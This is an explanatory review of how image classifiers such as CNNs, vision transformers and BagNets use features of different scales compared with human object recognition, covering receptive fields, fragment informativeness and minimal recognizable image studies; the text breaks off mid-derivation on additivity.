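# The Scale of the Features That Image Classifiers Use, Compared with Human Object Recognition

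## What is the scale of a visual feature?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph a label from a fixed list, such as "dog", "teapot" or "fire engine". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples. The standard training collection, ImageNet, holds about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Programmers don't specify what a dog looks like. The network learns this during training, and afterwards it is hard to tell from the outside which properties of a photograph the label depends on.

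A classifier could recognize a dog in a side-on photograph using features of different sizes. A patch of fur a few dozen pixels wide already rules out objects such as teapots and fire engines. The muzzle, with the nose above the mouth, rules out most other furry things. The outline of the whole body, with the head, back, legs and tail in their usual places, is enough to identify a dog even in a black paper cutout. All three features lead to the same label here, so good accuracy on ordinary photographs doesn't show which one a classifier uses. Relying on different features starts to produce different answers when the dog is shaved or half hidden behind a fence, or when a fur rug covers a chair.

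A feature is any property of the image that raises or lowers the score of a class. Its scale is the size of the region over which a classifier combines information into one piece of evidence for a class, measured in pixels or as a share of the image or object. The three routes use features of different scales. An animal's muzzle is a fragment, which is larger than an edge or a patch of texture but smaller than the whole animal.

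### From pixels to a class score

A photograph typically enters a classifier as a grid of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel. A convolutional network (CNN) processes this grid in layers. The first layer slides small filters, often 3 by 3 pixels, across the picture. Each filter is a table of weights. At every position, the network multiplies the pixel values under the filter by the weights and adds up the products, so one filter might give a large number wherever there is a vertical edge. Each filter produces its own map of responses, and the network usually sets negative responses to zero. The next layer applies new filters to these maps, so it can respond to combinations of edges, and later layers can respond to combinations of those combinations.

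Each number in a map is the output of one unit, and the unit's receptive field is the set of input pixels that can influence it. Receptive fields grow from layer to layer. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive the width r for a simple chain of L layers:

r = 1 + Σ (k_l − 1) · s_1 · s_2 · … · s_(l−1), summed over layers l = 1 to L

Here k_l is the width of the filters in layer l and s_l is the stride, the number of positions the filter moves at each step. Three layers of 3-pixel filters with stride 1 cover 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 7 pixels. If the first layer has stride 2 instead, the three layers cover 11 pixels. Real networks have many more layers. Araujo, Norris and Sim list final receptive fields of 195 pixels for AlexNet, 212 for VGG-16, and 483 for ResNet-50 and 1,507 for ResNet-152, both of which are wider than the picture.

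ResNet-50 ends with a coarse grid of 7 by 7 positions, and at each position p it has 2,048 numbers f_k(p), one from each of its final maps. Global average pooling replaces every map by its mean over the 49 positions. The score of class c is a weighted sum of these means (leaving out a constant):

s_c = Σ_k w_ck · (1/49) Σ_p f_k(p) = (1/49) Σ_p [ Σ_k w_ck · f_k(p) ]

In the right-hand form, the class score is an average of 49 local scores, so shuffling the 49 positions would not change it. Any sensitivity to where the dog's legs are must arise in the layers before the average. A final step called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one, by dividing exp(s_c) by the sum of the same quantity over all classes. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them, photograph by photograph, to raise the probability of the correct label. This procedure favours outlines over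 fur only if outlines help the network predict the correct label.

The vision transformer (ViT) in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) instead cuts the image into square patches, 196 of them for a 224-pixel image and 16-pixel patches. The network converts each patch into a list of numbers, adds a code for the patch's position, and puts one extra list, the classification token, in front. In every layer, self-attention gives each list a weighted mixture of information from all the others. After the last layer, the network computes the class scores from the classification token. The position codes initially contain no information about which patches are neighbours, so the network has to learn all spatial relations between patches from data.

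A ViT can relate a dog's nose to its tail in the first layer. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) measured how far attention reaches, averaging over 5,000 images. They found a mix of short and long distances in the lowest layers and only long distances in the highest. The short distances seem to matter, since large ViTs trained only on ImageNet, without pretraining on a larger dataset, did not develop local attention in their early layers and performed much worse.

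### Texture, local shape and configuration

Texture is a surface pattern, such as fur, gravel or brickwork, whose statistics stay much the same when small pieces of it are rearranged. Local shape means the contours within one part of an object, such as the curve of an ear, and how they relate to each other. Configuration, or global shape, is the arrangement of the parts across the whole object.

Researchers draw these distinctions slightly differently. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, define texture by repetitive patterns, rapid local variation and fine surface detail, so their definition depends on fineness as well as repetition. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, base the distinction on rearrangement, since two surfaces can appear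 to have the same texture even when their local features have shifted, provided certain statistics match. Rearrangement is easier to test, but the result depends on the size of the pieces. Shuffling the dog photograph in a 3 by 3 grid destroys the body plan, but an ear may well survive inside one of the 75-pixel pieces. A 6 by 6 grid reduces the pieces to about 37 pixels and breaks up many ears as well.

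The term "shape" is even less precise. Todd and Petrov (2022) argue in *The many facets of shape* that shape is a collection of many attributes and that no single definition suits every purpose. In everyday geometry, two figures have the same shape if moving, turning, mirroring and resizing one of them yields the other. If uneven stretching is also allowed, every circle has the same shape as every ellipse. So the statement that a network "uses shape" could mean that it uses the curve of one ear or the layout of the whole animal's body.

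### Three measures of scale

"Large feature" can mean three things, which discussions of classifiers often don't distinguish. The first is extent, the size of the image region that a piece of evidence comes from. The second is spatial frequency, or how fast brightness varies across the image. Low frequencies carry coarse form and high frequencies carry fine detail. The third is dependence on relations between distant regions, which means the evidence would disappear if the parts changed places.

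| Evidence for "dog" | Extent | Detail | Must distant parts be in place? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of fur across the flank | Large | Fine | No |
| Muzzle | Medium | Medium to fine | No, only the parts of the muzzle |
| Whole body in thin lines | Large | Fine | Yes |
| Whole body as a blurred silhouette | Large | Coarse | Yes |

A unit near the end of a CNN might have a receptive field of 200 pixels and respond in proportion to the amount of fur inside it. This feature is large in extent, but a slight blur would remove it, and swapping tufts from one end of an animal's flank to the other would not change the unit's response. Global average pooling has the same effect over the whole image. Burgert and colleagues point out that CNNs add up local statistics across positions, so a texture that fills the background as well as the object counts for more because it covers more area.

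Frequency alone is no better a guide to a feature's scale. A pencil sketch of a dog consists of thin lines that a strong enough blur would erase, but they convey the outline of the body. Conversely, a coarse feature may cover only a small part of an object. Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, found that the predictions of ViTs depend far less on high-frequency information than those of CNNs. This result is about coarseness, so it is equally consistent with a ViT that relies only on a blurry muzzle and one that uses the whole body.

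Receptive field size is the weakest evidence for the use of global shape, because it only sets an upper limit on the size of the features a network can use. Pixels inside the field do not all influence the output equally. In the example with three 3-pixel layers, the central pixel of the 7-by-7 field can reach the output unit by 49 different paths through the filters, and a corner pixel by just one. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, proved for simplified networks that influence falls off from the centre roughly like a bell curve. With n such layers, the theoretical field grows in proportion to n, but the region with any real influence, called the effective receptive field, grows only in proportion to √n, so it becomes a smaller share of the theoretical field as layers are added.

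They then checked trained networks by computing how much a tiny change to each pixel would alter a unit's output. In a classifier for 32-pixel images, the theoretical field was 74 pixels wide, but the effective field still did not fill the image after training. In a network for labelling street scenes, the theoretical field was 505 pixels wide, while the effective field was about 100 pixels in diameter before training and about 150 after it. Training enlarges the effective field, but it remains much smaller than the theoretical one.

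Access to every pixel does not determine the scale of the features a network uses, as the fur example shows. Doshi and colleagues compared two ViTs of the same design, both with access to the whole image from the first layer. One was trained on category labels and the other on images paired with text, and their ImageNet accuracies were close, at 76.35% and 74.96% respectively. The researchers tested both networks on pairs of pictures built from the same patches, arranged to depict a different object in each picture. The label-trained network recognised both objects in 23.61% of the pairs, compared with 77.78% for the text-trained one. Since both networks had the same access to the image, the difference must come from how they used the information.

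### Sufficient and necessary features

A feature is sufficient for an answer if the classifier still gives that answer when the rest of the image is removed. It is necessary if the classifier stops giving that answer when the feature is removed. Cropping a photograph to the muzzle tests whether the muzzle is sufficient, and painting over only the muzzle tests whether it is necessary.

A feature can easily be sufficient without being necessary, because photographs are redundant. The muzzle alone may be enough for the network to label a dog correctly, but the network may also label the dog correctly with the muzzle covered, since the fur and legs are still visible. Conversely, a faint outline may contribute to every correct answer without ever being enough by itself.

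In practice both properties are matters of degree. Burgert and colleagues suppress one kind of cue at a time and divide the remaining accuracy by the accuracy on the original images. A classifier that keeps 90% of its accuracy without fine texture has little need for texture on those images, but the figure doesn't show how accurate it would be with texture alone. They also distinguish relying on a cue from preferring it. When an image contains two cues that point to different classes, a network may follow the more conspicuous one, even if it could classify ordinary photographs well without that cue. The well-known claim that CNNs are biased towards texture came from a conflict test of this sort. All these interventions also make the image unusual. A grey square over the muzzle removes the muzzle and adds four sharp edges, and both changes may contribute to a fall in accuracy.

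### Parts and relations in human recognition

Psychologists had a theory of feature scale before deep networks could classify photographs. In *Recognition-by-Components*, Biederman (1987) proposed that people recognise objects from a set of at most 36 simple volumes, called geons, and from the relations between them. Geons include blocks, cylinders, wedges and cones. In his account, the visual system extracts edges and divides the object where its outline turns sharply inwards. It identifies each part from properties of its edges that stay the same from most viewpoints, such as whether they are straight or curved and whether they are parallel. It then matches the arrangement of parts against memory, so a cylinder with an arc on its side is recognised as a cup, and one with the arc on top as a pail.

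The relations between parts do much to distinguish one object from another. Biederman estimated that 36 geons and a handful of relations (relative size, above or below, where the parts join) yield 74,649 objects with two parts and about 154 million with three. He put the number of objects a person can readily tell apart at about 30,000, so two or three parts in the right arrangement should usually be enough to identify an object. He gave texture and colour a secondary role, except for materials such as sand or water and for a few objects, such as hairbrushes, that seem to need a patch of texture in their description.

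His experiments tested whether an object's parts are sufficient for recognition and whether they are necessary, and he used those terms himself. To test sufficiency, he showed people line drawings for a tenth of a second. When the drawings included only three or four parts of objects that needed six or nine to look complete, people named almost 90% correctly. They also named simple line drawings about as fast as colour photographs. To test necessity, he deleted contour at the joints between parts, so that the remaining lines seemed to run on from one part into the next. The median error rate was 100%, and people who had seen the intact drawings beforehand still failed on more than 60% after five seconds. When he removed the same amount of contour from the middle of lines, where the eye can fill the gap, people did well given enough time.

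This is good evidence that a few parts are enough to recognise an object. The evidence that people need those parts is narrower, because the drawings lacked the fur, colour and shading that people could use in a photograph. Biederman also acknowledged that none of the experiments tested his particular set of geons. Pears and apples remain a problem for his scheme, because people tell them apart at a glance even though neither has the edges and corners from which the scheme derives its parts.

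When CNNs became good at classifying photographs, many researchers expected them to build up shape in a similar way, from edges to parts to objects. *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity* (Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck, 2016) gave this expectation some of its best early support. Its stimuli were sets of three geons: a base, a version that differed in a property unaffected by viewpoint (such as a curved axis instead of a straight one), and a version that differed in proportion, by at least as much in pixels. People find the first kind of change more striking, and the internal responses of the three CNNs tested usually changed more for it too. The networks were weakest on straight versus curved axes, a difference people reliably notice. Kubilius and colleagues cautioned that these results do not mean the networks recognise objects by Biederman's scheme.

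They also tested drawings of 61 everyday objects in colour, in greyscale and as solid black silhouettes. The networks named 80 to 90% of the colour drawings correctly. Removing the colour lowered their accuracy by about 15%, and filling the objects with black lowered it by a further 30%. On the silhouettes, the networks were far above chance but about 20% below people. The networks had an advantage because they chose from 61 names, while people chose from 657.

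A black silhouette has no surface texture inside it, so the networks must have used contour. But the silhouette of a dog includes the profile of an ear, a muzzle and a tail, and any one of these might be enough for the label. The experiment doesn't show whether a network used the whole outline or only a distinctive part of it. Kubilius and colleagues suspected that something was missing at the larger scale, and suggested that CNNs might need extra layers that explicitly represent the structure of objects to match people on silhouettes.

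## How small a fragment of an object is enough to recognise it?

Cropping a dog's silhouette down to one ear would show whether the ear is enough to recognise the dog. To find out how small such a fragment can be, researchers can either calculate how much information fragments of different sizes carry about the class or shrink real pictures until recognition fails.

### Why medium-sized fragments carry the most information

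Ullman, Vidal-Naquet and Sali (2002) argued in *Visual features of intermediate complexity and their use in classification* that medium-sized fragments are best for telling a class of objects from everything else. A short edge turns up in almost every face, but also in most pictures without a face. A complete face cut from one photograph hardly ever matches a picture without a face, but it rarely matches a new face either. An eye region is a compromise, because many faces have a similar one and few other things do.

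Mutual information puts a number on this trade-off. Let F be 1 if the fragment occurs in an image and 0 if it doesn't, and let C be the class, here face or non-face. The entropy H(F) = −Σ p log₂ p measures how uncertain F is, in bits. It is 1 bit if the fragment occurs in half of all images and 0 if it occurs in all of them or none. H(F|C) is the average uncertainty that remains once the class is known. The mutual information is the difference:

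I(F;C) = H(F) − H(F|C)

Ullman and colleagues expressed the mutual information between a fragment and a class as the drop in uncertainty about the class when one learns whether the fragment is present. This always equals the drop in uncertainty about whether the fragment is present when one learns the class.

Suppose that half of all images show faces, and that an eye region occurs in 60% of the faces and 5% of the other images. It then occurs in 32.5% of all images, so H(F) is 0.91 bits. Among faces the uncertainty is 0.97 bits and among non-faces 0.29 bits, which averages to 0.63. The eye region therefore carries 0.91 − 0.63 = 0.28 bits. The same calculation for an edge and a whole-face template, again with invented frequencies, gives much less:

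| Fragment | Share of faces | Share of non-faces | H(F) | Left once the class is known | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | 90% | 70% | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.05 bits |
| Eye region | 60% | 5% | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.28 bits |
| Whole-face template | 10% | 0% | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.05 bits |

Ullman and colleagues chose fragments by their mutual information, which they called merit. They decided how much a match should count by the fragment's weight, which is the logarithm of how many times more often it occurs inside the class than outside. The template has a very large weight because a match is conclusive, but it has little merit because it matches only one image in 20.

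The real fragments came from 138 photographs of faces, about 40 pixels wide, and 40 photographs of cars. A program cut out more than 10,000 fragments, searched for each one in every image, and calculated its merit on the assumption that 5% of images contain the class. The best face fragment had a merit of 0.20 bits. When 5% of images contain faces, the total uncertainty about the class is about 0.29 bits, so this fragment removed roughly 70% of it. When the program varied the size of a fragment around a fixed point, merit usually peaked at a medium size, with a median of 11% of the object's size. The peak size varied widely (a standard deviation of 16 percentage points), so 11% is not the best size for every fragment.

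Informativeness also peaked at intermediate resolution. The most informative fragments were either medium-sized and sharp or larger and somewhat blurred, and for cars the best ones were mostly coarse. Ullman and colleagues therefore wrote about intermediate complexity, not just intermediate size.

They then built a simple classifier from the fragments. For each part of the face, such as the hairline, it took the best-matching fragment, added up the weights of the matches, and compared the total with a threshold. With fragments of the most informative sizes, it found 95.6% of new faces without a false alarm. The errors with other sizes were as expected from the trade-off. Fragments covering 4% of the face found 97% of faces but produced false alarms on 30.4% of the other images. Fragments covering 33% of the face produced no false alarms but found only 39% of faces.

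The classifier had no explicit record of how the fragments were arranged, yet its response fell when the researchers cut a face into a grid and shuffled the pieces. This process splits many of the larger fragments, and since the fragments overlap, each one also constrains its neighbours. So a classifier can be sensitive to the arrangement of parts even if none of its features covers the whole object.

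The information argument shows that large features are hard to make general, but not that they are uninformative. The whole-face template rarely matches a new face because it is a rigid piece of one photograph, and new faces differ from it in many small ways. A detector that responded to the layout of any face, firing on 95% of faces and 1% of other images, would carry about 0.82 bits, nearly three times as much as the eye region. A deep network might learn such a detector, given enough examples.

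People seem to benefit from the kind of information that Ullman and colleagues calculated. In *Mutual Information of Image Fragments Predicts Categorization in Humans* (2007), a fragment's mutual information correlated with how well people categorised it and with the size of an electrical brain response about 270 milliseconds after it appeared. These results are for fragments shown on their own, and a person looking at a complete face could be relying on something else.

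### Shrinking a picture until people fail

In 2016 Ullman, now with Assif, Fetaya and Harari, measured directly how much of a picture people need. The Weizmann Institute's *Atoms Of Recognition In Human And Computer Vision* is the project page for the experiment. The researchers started with ten images of different objects, among them an eagle and an aeroplane, and searched each one as follows:

1. Show the picture to a group of people. If at least half of them name the object, make five slightly reduced versions. Four are crops, each about 20% smaller and anchored at a different corner, and the fifth shows the same region at 20% lower resolution.
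2. Show each reduced version to new people. Every version that at least half of them recognise gets five reduced versions of its own.
3. Stop when people recognise none of the five. The last recognisable piece is a minimal recognisable configuration (MIRC), and the versions below it are sub-MIRCs.

An image 50 pixels wide would take seven such reductions to reach about 10 pixels. The number of pieces grows quickly, and the researchers tested 3,553 of them on about 14,000 people online. Each person saw only one piece of any image, because someone who has just seen the whole eagle would recognise its wing much more easily. People could look at each piece for as long as they liked.

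The ten images contained an average of 15.1 MIRCs each (standard deviation 7.6). The eagle's head and wing each contain MIRCs, so neither part is needed to recognise the eagle when the whole bird is visible.

In *Minimal Images in Deep Neural Networks*, Srivastava, Ben-Yosef and Boix (2019) give 10 by 10 pixels as an example of how small the pieces can be. The human MIRCs they map for comparison have sides of 35 to 45% of the image's shorter side, which for a square image is 12 to 20% of the area. Pixel count and area measure different things because the procedure reduces both extent and resolution. One MIRC may be a small, sharp piece of an object and another a larger, quite blurred region.

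Recognition failed abruptly, and this finding attracted the most attention. The recognition gap is the share of people who recognise a MIRC minus the share who recognise its reduced version. If 90% recognise the first and 20% the second, the gap is 0.7. The average gap was 0.71. The 50% criterion guarantees some gap, but a drop from 52% to 48% would have been enough to meet it. For the computer vision models of the time, the gap on the same pieces was only 0.14, with a standard deviation of 0.24 across cases. The models also did badly on the MIRCs themselves, and Srivastava and colleagues note that even networks trained on such pieces did badly.

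Ullman and his co-authors concluded that human vision "uses features and processes that are not used by current models". They proposed that recognition has two stages. A quick and not very accurate first pass suggests a few candidate classes. Each candidate then triggers a more detailed interpretation specific to that class, which checks whether the expected parts are in the right places. A missing sliver of contour might make this check fail, which would explain why such a small reduction has such a large effect.

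Brain recordings give this proposal some support. In *Neural correlates of minimal recognizable configurations in the human brain*, Casile, Cordier and colleagues tested 12 epilepsy patients who had electrodes implanted for medical reasons. The patients saw the sub-MIRCs, then the MIRCs, then the complete objects, and then the same sub-MIRCs again. The recognition rate was at first 87 percentage points higher for MIRCs than for sub-MIRCs, a slightly larger gap than in the original experiment. On the second showing, the rate for sub-MIRCs rose by 78 points, almost to the rate for MIRCs.

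The pictures had not changed, so whether a fragment is enough to recognise an object depends on what the observer already expects as well as on the fragment.

When the patients looked at MIRCs, the recordings also suggested that the frontal lobe influenced the temporal lobe early on, and that the temporal lobe then influenced the frontal lobe more strongly. For sub-MIRCs, only the influence of the temporal lobe on the frontal lobe appeared. Casile and colleagues see this as a sign of top-down signals about the object's identity. The pattern fits the two-stage proposal well, but the method infers influence from statistical relations between electrodes, and only six patients had enough electrodes in both areas for the analysis.

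### Networks have minimal images of their own

The small gap in the models' results in 2016 could mean that networks' recognition declines gradually. It could also mean that the experiment tested the wrong pieces, since people had chosen them all. Srivastava and colleagues therefore searched for the pieces at which networks fail.

In one study, researchers tested three CNNs (VGG-16, Inception and a ResNet) on square crops from 500 ImageNet photographs. For a given crop size, they cut out the square at every possible position, enlarged it to the network's input size, and recorded whether the correct label was among the network's top five guesses. They then compared each result with the result for a slightly different crop. In one version, the crop moved by a single pixel, so it lost one row or column and gained another on the opposite side. In the other, its sides shrank by two pixels. A crop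 counted as fragile if the change turned a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right.

ResNet was the worst affected. Shrinking could change its answer for almost 2% of crops that were 80% as wide as the photograph's shorter side, and for almost 8% of crops that were 20% as wide. These figures include a crop if any of the possible ways of shrinking it changed the answer. A stricter count, closer to the definition of a MIRC, includes a crop only if all of them did, and about 0.4% of the smaller crops met this condition. Most crops were stable, but a photograph contains tens of thousands of possible crops, and some failures occurred on crops that showed most of the picture.

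CNNs' known sensitivity to an object's position does not seem to fully explain why their labels change when the crop window moves by one pixel. Srivastava and colleagues tested this explanation with a small network trained on 32-pixel images. When they moved a complete 12-pixel picture across a black background, 75% of one-pixel moves changed the network's answer. Pooling over the whole image reduced this to 10%. The same pooling did little for crops, and about 65% of 12-pixel crops still changed label when the window moved by one pixel. Pooling can cancel a change of position, but moving the window also changes what is in the picture. Training on crops and standard regularisation made these label changes less common but did not eliminate them.

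People react far less to these particular changes. The researchers showed people 40 of the networks' fragile pairs. A separate group of 20 saw each picture and chose from ten broad categories. Their success rates within a pair differed by 14.5% on average, while the networks' confidence in the right class differed by 56%. With groups of 20, chance alone can easily produce a 10-point difference on a single pair, so the real human gap may be smaller.

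For six of the images from the 2016 experiment, Srivastava and colleagues also compared the smallest pieces that people and networks could recognise, using the same crop size for both. They found an average of 5.3 pieces per image for people and 13.4 for networks, and the locations overlapped by less than 6%. The human pieces centred on meaningful parts, such as the eagle's head and wing, whereas many of the networks' pieces were mostly background. I would trust the locations more than the counts, because the researchers tried every position for the networks but moved in steps of 20% for people.

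In *On the Minimal Recognizable Image Patch* (Fonaryov and Lindenbaum, 2020), the number of minimal patches found for a network depended heavily on how they were counted. Using a definition similar to that of a minimal recognizable configuration (MIRC), the study found 51.5 patches per image. Leaving out patches that were one-pixel shifts of each other reduced this to 20.6, not far from the 15.1 found for people in 2016.

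Their main aim was to find the smallest patch from which a network can classify an image at all. They used greyscale images of 32 by 32 pixels from ten categories, including aeroplanes, cats, frogs and trees, and trained a separate network for each patch size from 32 pixels down to 2. Each network cut the image into overlapping patches, enlarged each patch to 32 by 32 pixels and scored it for all ten categories. It then kept the highest score for each category from any patch, so it had to find the most informative patch by itself.

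Patches of 12 by 12 pixels, or 14% of the image, were enough for 50% accuracy, where guessing would give 10%. Some categories needed less because a wheel, an eye or some foliage identified them, while birds and cats needed larger patches. The images fit tightly around their objects, so 14% of the image is roughly 14% of the object's extent. This is close to the 11% at which Ullman and colleagues found that information peaked, but the two figures are not strictly comparable, since the 11% is an optimum and the 14% depends on the choice of 50% accuracy as the target.

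Average accuracy fell smoothly as the patches got smaller, but in 3,492 of the 5,000 test images, the network's confidence in the right class fell by more than 0.5 when the patch shrank by just two pixels. This drop came at a different patch size for each image, so it didn't show up in the average. The mean drop from the network's own minimal patches to the best smaller patch was 0.64.

Fonaryov and Lindenbaum then tested their networks on the human MIRCs of an aeroplane and a bird. The mean drop was only 0.11, much as in 2016. They suspect this is because the networks had fewer possible answers. People in the 2016 experiment could name any object, while the network only had to distinguish an aeroplane from nine other things. A piece that a person can't recognise may still be enough for that choice, so the network need not fail at the point where people do. The difference in possible answers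 would also explain why people can't recognise most of the network's smallest patches.

Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, repeated the 2016 search with a network in the place of the observers. Their network, BagNet-33, bases its evidence on regions of 33 by 33 pixels. At each step the program kept the crop or blurred version with the highest probability for the correct class, and it stopped when all of them fell below 0.5. On the original images the gap was 0.99. The calculation was even a cautious one, since it compared each minimal piece with the best of its reduced versions and not with the worst. (*A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks* applies a similar search to networks with other limits on their receptive fields.)

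Put together, the results depend mainly on who chose the pieces:

| Who chose the pieces | Gap for people | Gap for networks or other models |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.71 (2016 experiment) | 0.14 (2016 experiment); 0.11 (Fonaryov and Lindenbaum) |
| A network | 0.145 (Srivastava and colleagues) | 0.56 (Srivastava and colleagues); 0.64 (Fonaryov and Lindenbaum); 0.99 (Funke and colleagues) |

The human and network gaps are not strictly comparable, because a human gap is a difference between shares of people, while most of the network gaps are differences in probability. Softmax can turn a moderate change in scores into a large change in probability. With two classes, for example, a lead of 4 points gives a probability of 0.98 and a deficit of 4 points gives 0.02. Even so, the table shows fairly clearly that people and networks both fail abruptly on pieces at the edge of their own ability,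 and much less abruptly on pieces at the edge of the other's.

This removes one argument from 2016, because a sharp drop that is not unique to human vision can't by itself show that people use features that networks lack. Funke and colleagues add that the same reasoning, applied in reverse, would lead to the absurd conclusion that human vision lacks something critical for recognition, since people do poorly on the networks' pieces. People and networks still differ in the pieces they can use. Networks can classify an image from fragments that mean nothing to a person, including bits of background, and their answers can change when a crop changes by an amount that people hardly notice.

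### A test on video from 2026

The still-image tests used CNNs from the 2010s. *Human–AI Divergence in Ego-Centric Action Recognition under Spatial and Spatiotemporal Manipulations* (Rahmaniboldaji, Rybansky and colleagues, 2026) applied the MIRC procedure to a vision transformer, using actions instead of objects. The study used 36 short kitchen videos filmed from the cook's point of view. Online participants typed what was happening in up to three words, and the researchers kept cropping the videos towards the corners until fewer than half of the participants got it right. The model, Side4Video, combines an image encoder, trained on pictures paired with text, with a small added network that learns to recognise actions.

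To make the comparison fairer, the researchers set a separate confidence threshold for each action. If people recognised 59% of an action's minimal videos, the researchers set the threshold so that 59% of the model's confidence values exceeded it, and measured the drop in confidence only for the videos above it. The human gap was between 31 and 43 points for all 14 verbs. The model's gap ranged from −2 to +19 points, and was within about one point of zero for seven verbs. A negative gap means the model became slightly more confident when part of the picture was removed.

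Little seems to have changed since 2016, but people again chose the pieces, so the result belongs in the top row of the table, where small gaps are expected for models. Some of the gaps are also small because the model's confidence was low to begin with. One example threshold for the verb "put" is 0.15, and confidence that starts near 0.15 can't fall by 40 points.

An analysis of the videos' content showed that people tended to fail when a crop removed the hand or the object it was handling. The model depended more on other objects in the scene and on simpler visual properties spread across the picture. So a more recent architecture and training on text did not make this model rely on the same fragments as people. However, kitchen scenes offer a lot of context, and a test on actions doesn't show how well large current models would recognise a cropped image of an eagle.

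### From a sufficient fragment to the one in use

A network that recognises an object from a cropped fragment doesn't necessarily rely on that fragment in the full photograph, as an experiment by Funke and colleagues shows. They trained a ResNet-50 to decide whether a drawing contained a closed outline or only open lines, and it reached 99.95% accuracy. BagNet-33 can't follow an outline across the picture, but it still got close to 90%, apparently by detecting the end of a line next to a short edge. In the training drawings, only the main figure had edges that short.

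A small fragment was therefore nearly enough for the task. To find out whether ResNet-50 also used it, the researchers added short edges to the distracting lines, which made the fragment an unreliable clue. BagNet-33 failed on these drawings but ResNet-50 still did well, so ResNet-50 can't have depended heavily on that fragment. It hadn't learned a general idea of a closed outline either, because its accuracy fell almost to chance when the thickness of the lines changed.

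The same caution applies to photographs, where a network may have features that respond only when several parts are present. A crop of one part would never activate these features, so cropping tests can't detect them. The tests therefore give a lower limit on the scale a network needs, but provide little evidence about the largest scale it uses.

Enlarging the crop may also cause a network to fail even when the fragment contains enough evidence to recognise the object. A 75-pixel square that fills a 224-pixel input is magnified three times, so a hair two pixels wide becomes six pixels wide. The filters in the first layers still cover only a few pixels, so an area that used to include several hairs now contains only a smooth change in brightness. Interpolation adds no fine detail, so the enlarged picture has little high-frequency content. This should affect texture most, because texture depends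 on fine detail at a particular size, and a test with enlarged crops could easily underestimate its usefulness.

Srivastava and colleagues checked whether resizing explained their results. They found the same fragility with crops that were already 224 pixels wide and needed no enlargement. With their small network, they also left crops at their original size and filled the rest of the input with black, which gave similar results. Resizing is therefore unlikely to cause the sudden changes of answer. However, the smallest sufficient size might still be different without enlargement, and a black surround adds edges of its own.

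Fonaryov and Lindenbaum avoided most of the mismatch by training a new network on the enlarged patches of each size. Enlarging the patches to other sizes changed accuracy by less than 5%. The network trained only on 12-pixel patches reached 50% accuracy, which shows that patches this small contain useful information. But a classifier trained on whole images might not have learned to use that information, because it might be able to recognise objects without it.

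## How well can a classifier do with small patches alone?

The small-patch networks of Fonaryov and Lindenbaum sorted images into only ten categories. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, showed that small patches are still quite useful on ImageNet, even though it has 1,000 categories, including more than a hundred breeds of dog. Their networks, called BagNets, score every small patch of a photograph separately and average the scores, with no record of where each patch was.

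The name comes from bag-of-features models, a leading approach before deep learning. These models sort small patches into a vocabulary of "visual words", count how often each word occurs in an image, and classify the image from the counts. The best of them ranked the correct label among their five highest-scoring classes for about 75% of ImageNet images, a measure called top-5 accuracy.

A BagNet is a ResNet-50 with 1-by-1 filters in place of most of the 3-by-3 ones. A 1-by-1 filter combines the numbers at a single position and brings in nothing from the neighbouring positions, so the receptive field stops growing early. Brendel and Bethge built versions with final receptive fields of 9, 17 and 33 pixels. The effect is the same as cutting the image into overlapping patches and running one network on each of them. If the patches are x_1 to x_N, the score of class c is

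s_c = (1/N) Σ_p w_c · f(x_p)

Here f turns a patch into 2,048 numbers, and w_c holds the weight of each number for class c. An ordinary ResNet-50 also averages local scores, but its f can depend on the whole image, while a BagNet's f depends on one patch. Both f and w_c are the same at every position, so rearranging the patches would not change the score. Brendel and Bethge point out that five loose wheels would give a BagNet more evidence for a bicycle than a normal photograph of a bicycle would.

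With 17-pixel patches, which cover 0.6% of a 224-pixel image, top-5 accuracy was 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet's. With 33-pixel patches (2.2% of the image), it was 87.6%. *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (2021) lists 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. So a network that uses no features larger than 33 pixels, and no information about how the patches are arranged, scores about five percentage points lower than an ordinary ResNet-50.

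Since a BagNet averages its patch scores, the patches that contribute most are easy to find. For the tench, a large fish, they often show fingers against a greenish background, because people in the photographs are holding the fish. The model relies on beaks to identify flamingos, which leads it to confuse them with storks, and on printed text to identify book jackets, although text also appears on T-shirts. A beak is a local shape, not a texture, so a BagNet's success doesn't show that texture is enough. The strength of each patch's score matters surprisingly little. When Brendel and Bethge replaced scores above a threshold with ones and the rest with zeros, top-5 accuracy stayed within 3 to 4 points of the original for some thresholds. A BagNet can apparently classify most images by counting the patches that favour each class.

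### Do ordinary networks behave like BagNets?

Brendel and Bethge also looked for signs that VGG-16, ResNet-50, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-169 (another deep CNN) work like BagNets. The correlation between a BagNet's class scores and VGG-16's was 0.70 for 9-pixel patches, 0.79 for 17 pixels and 0.88 for 33 pixels. This is weak evidence, since any two networks that usually give the right answer will have correlated scores.

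Additivity is a more specific test. Suppose that covering a dog's eye lowers a BagNet's dog score by 2 and covering its paw lowers it by 3. Covering both must then lower it by 5, as long as the two covered areas are too far apart to fall within the same patch. For separate changes δ_1, δ_2 and so on to an image x:

s(x) − s(x + Σ_i δ_i) = Σ_i [s(x) − s(x + δ_i)]

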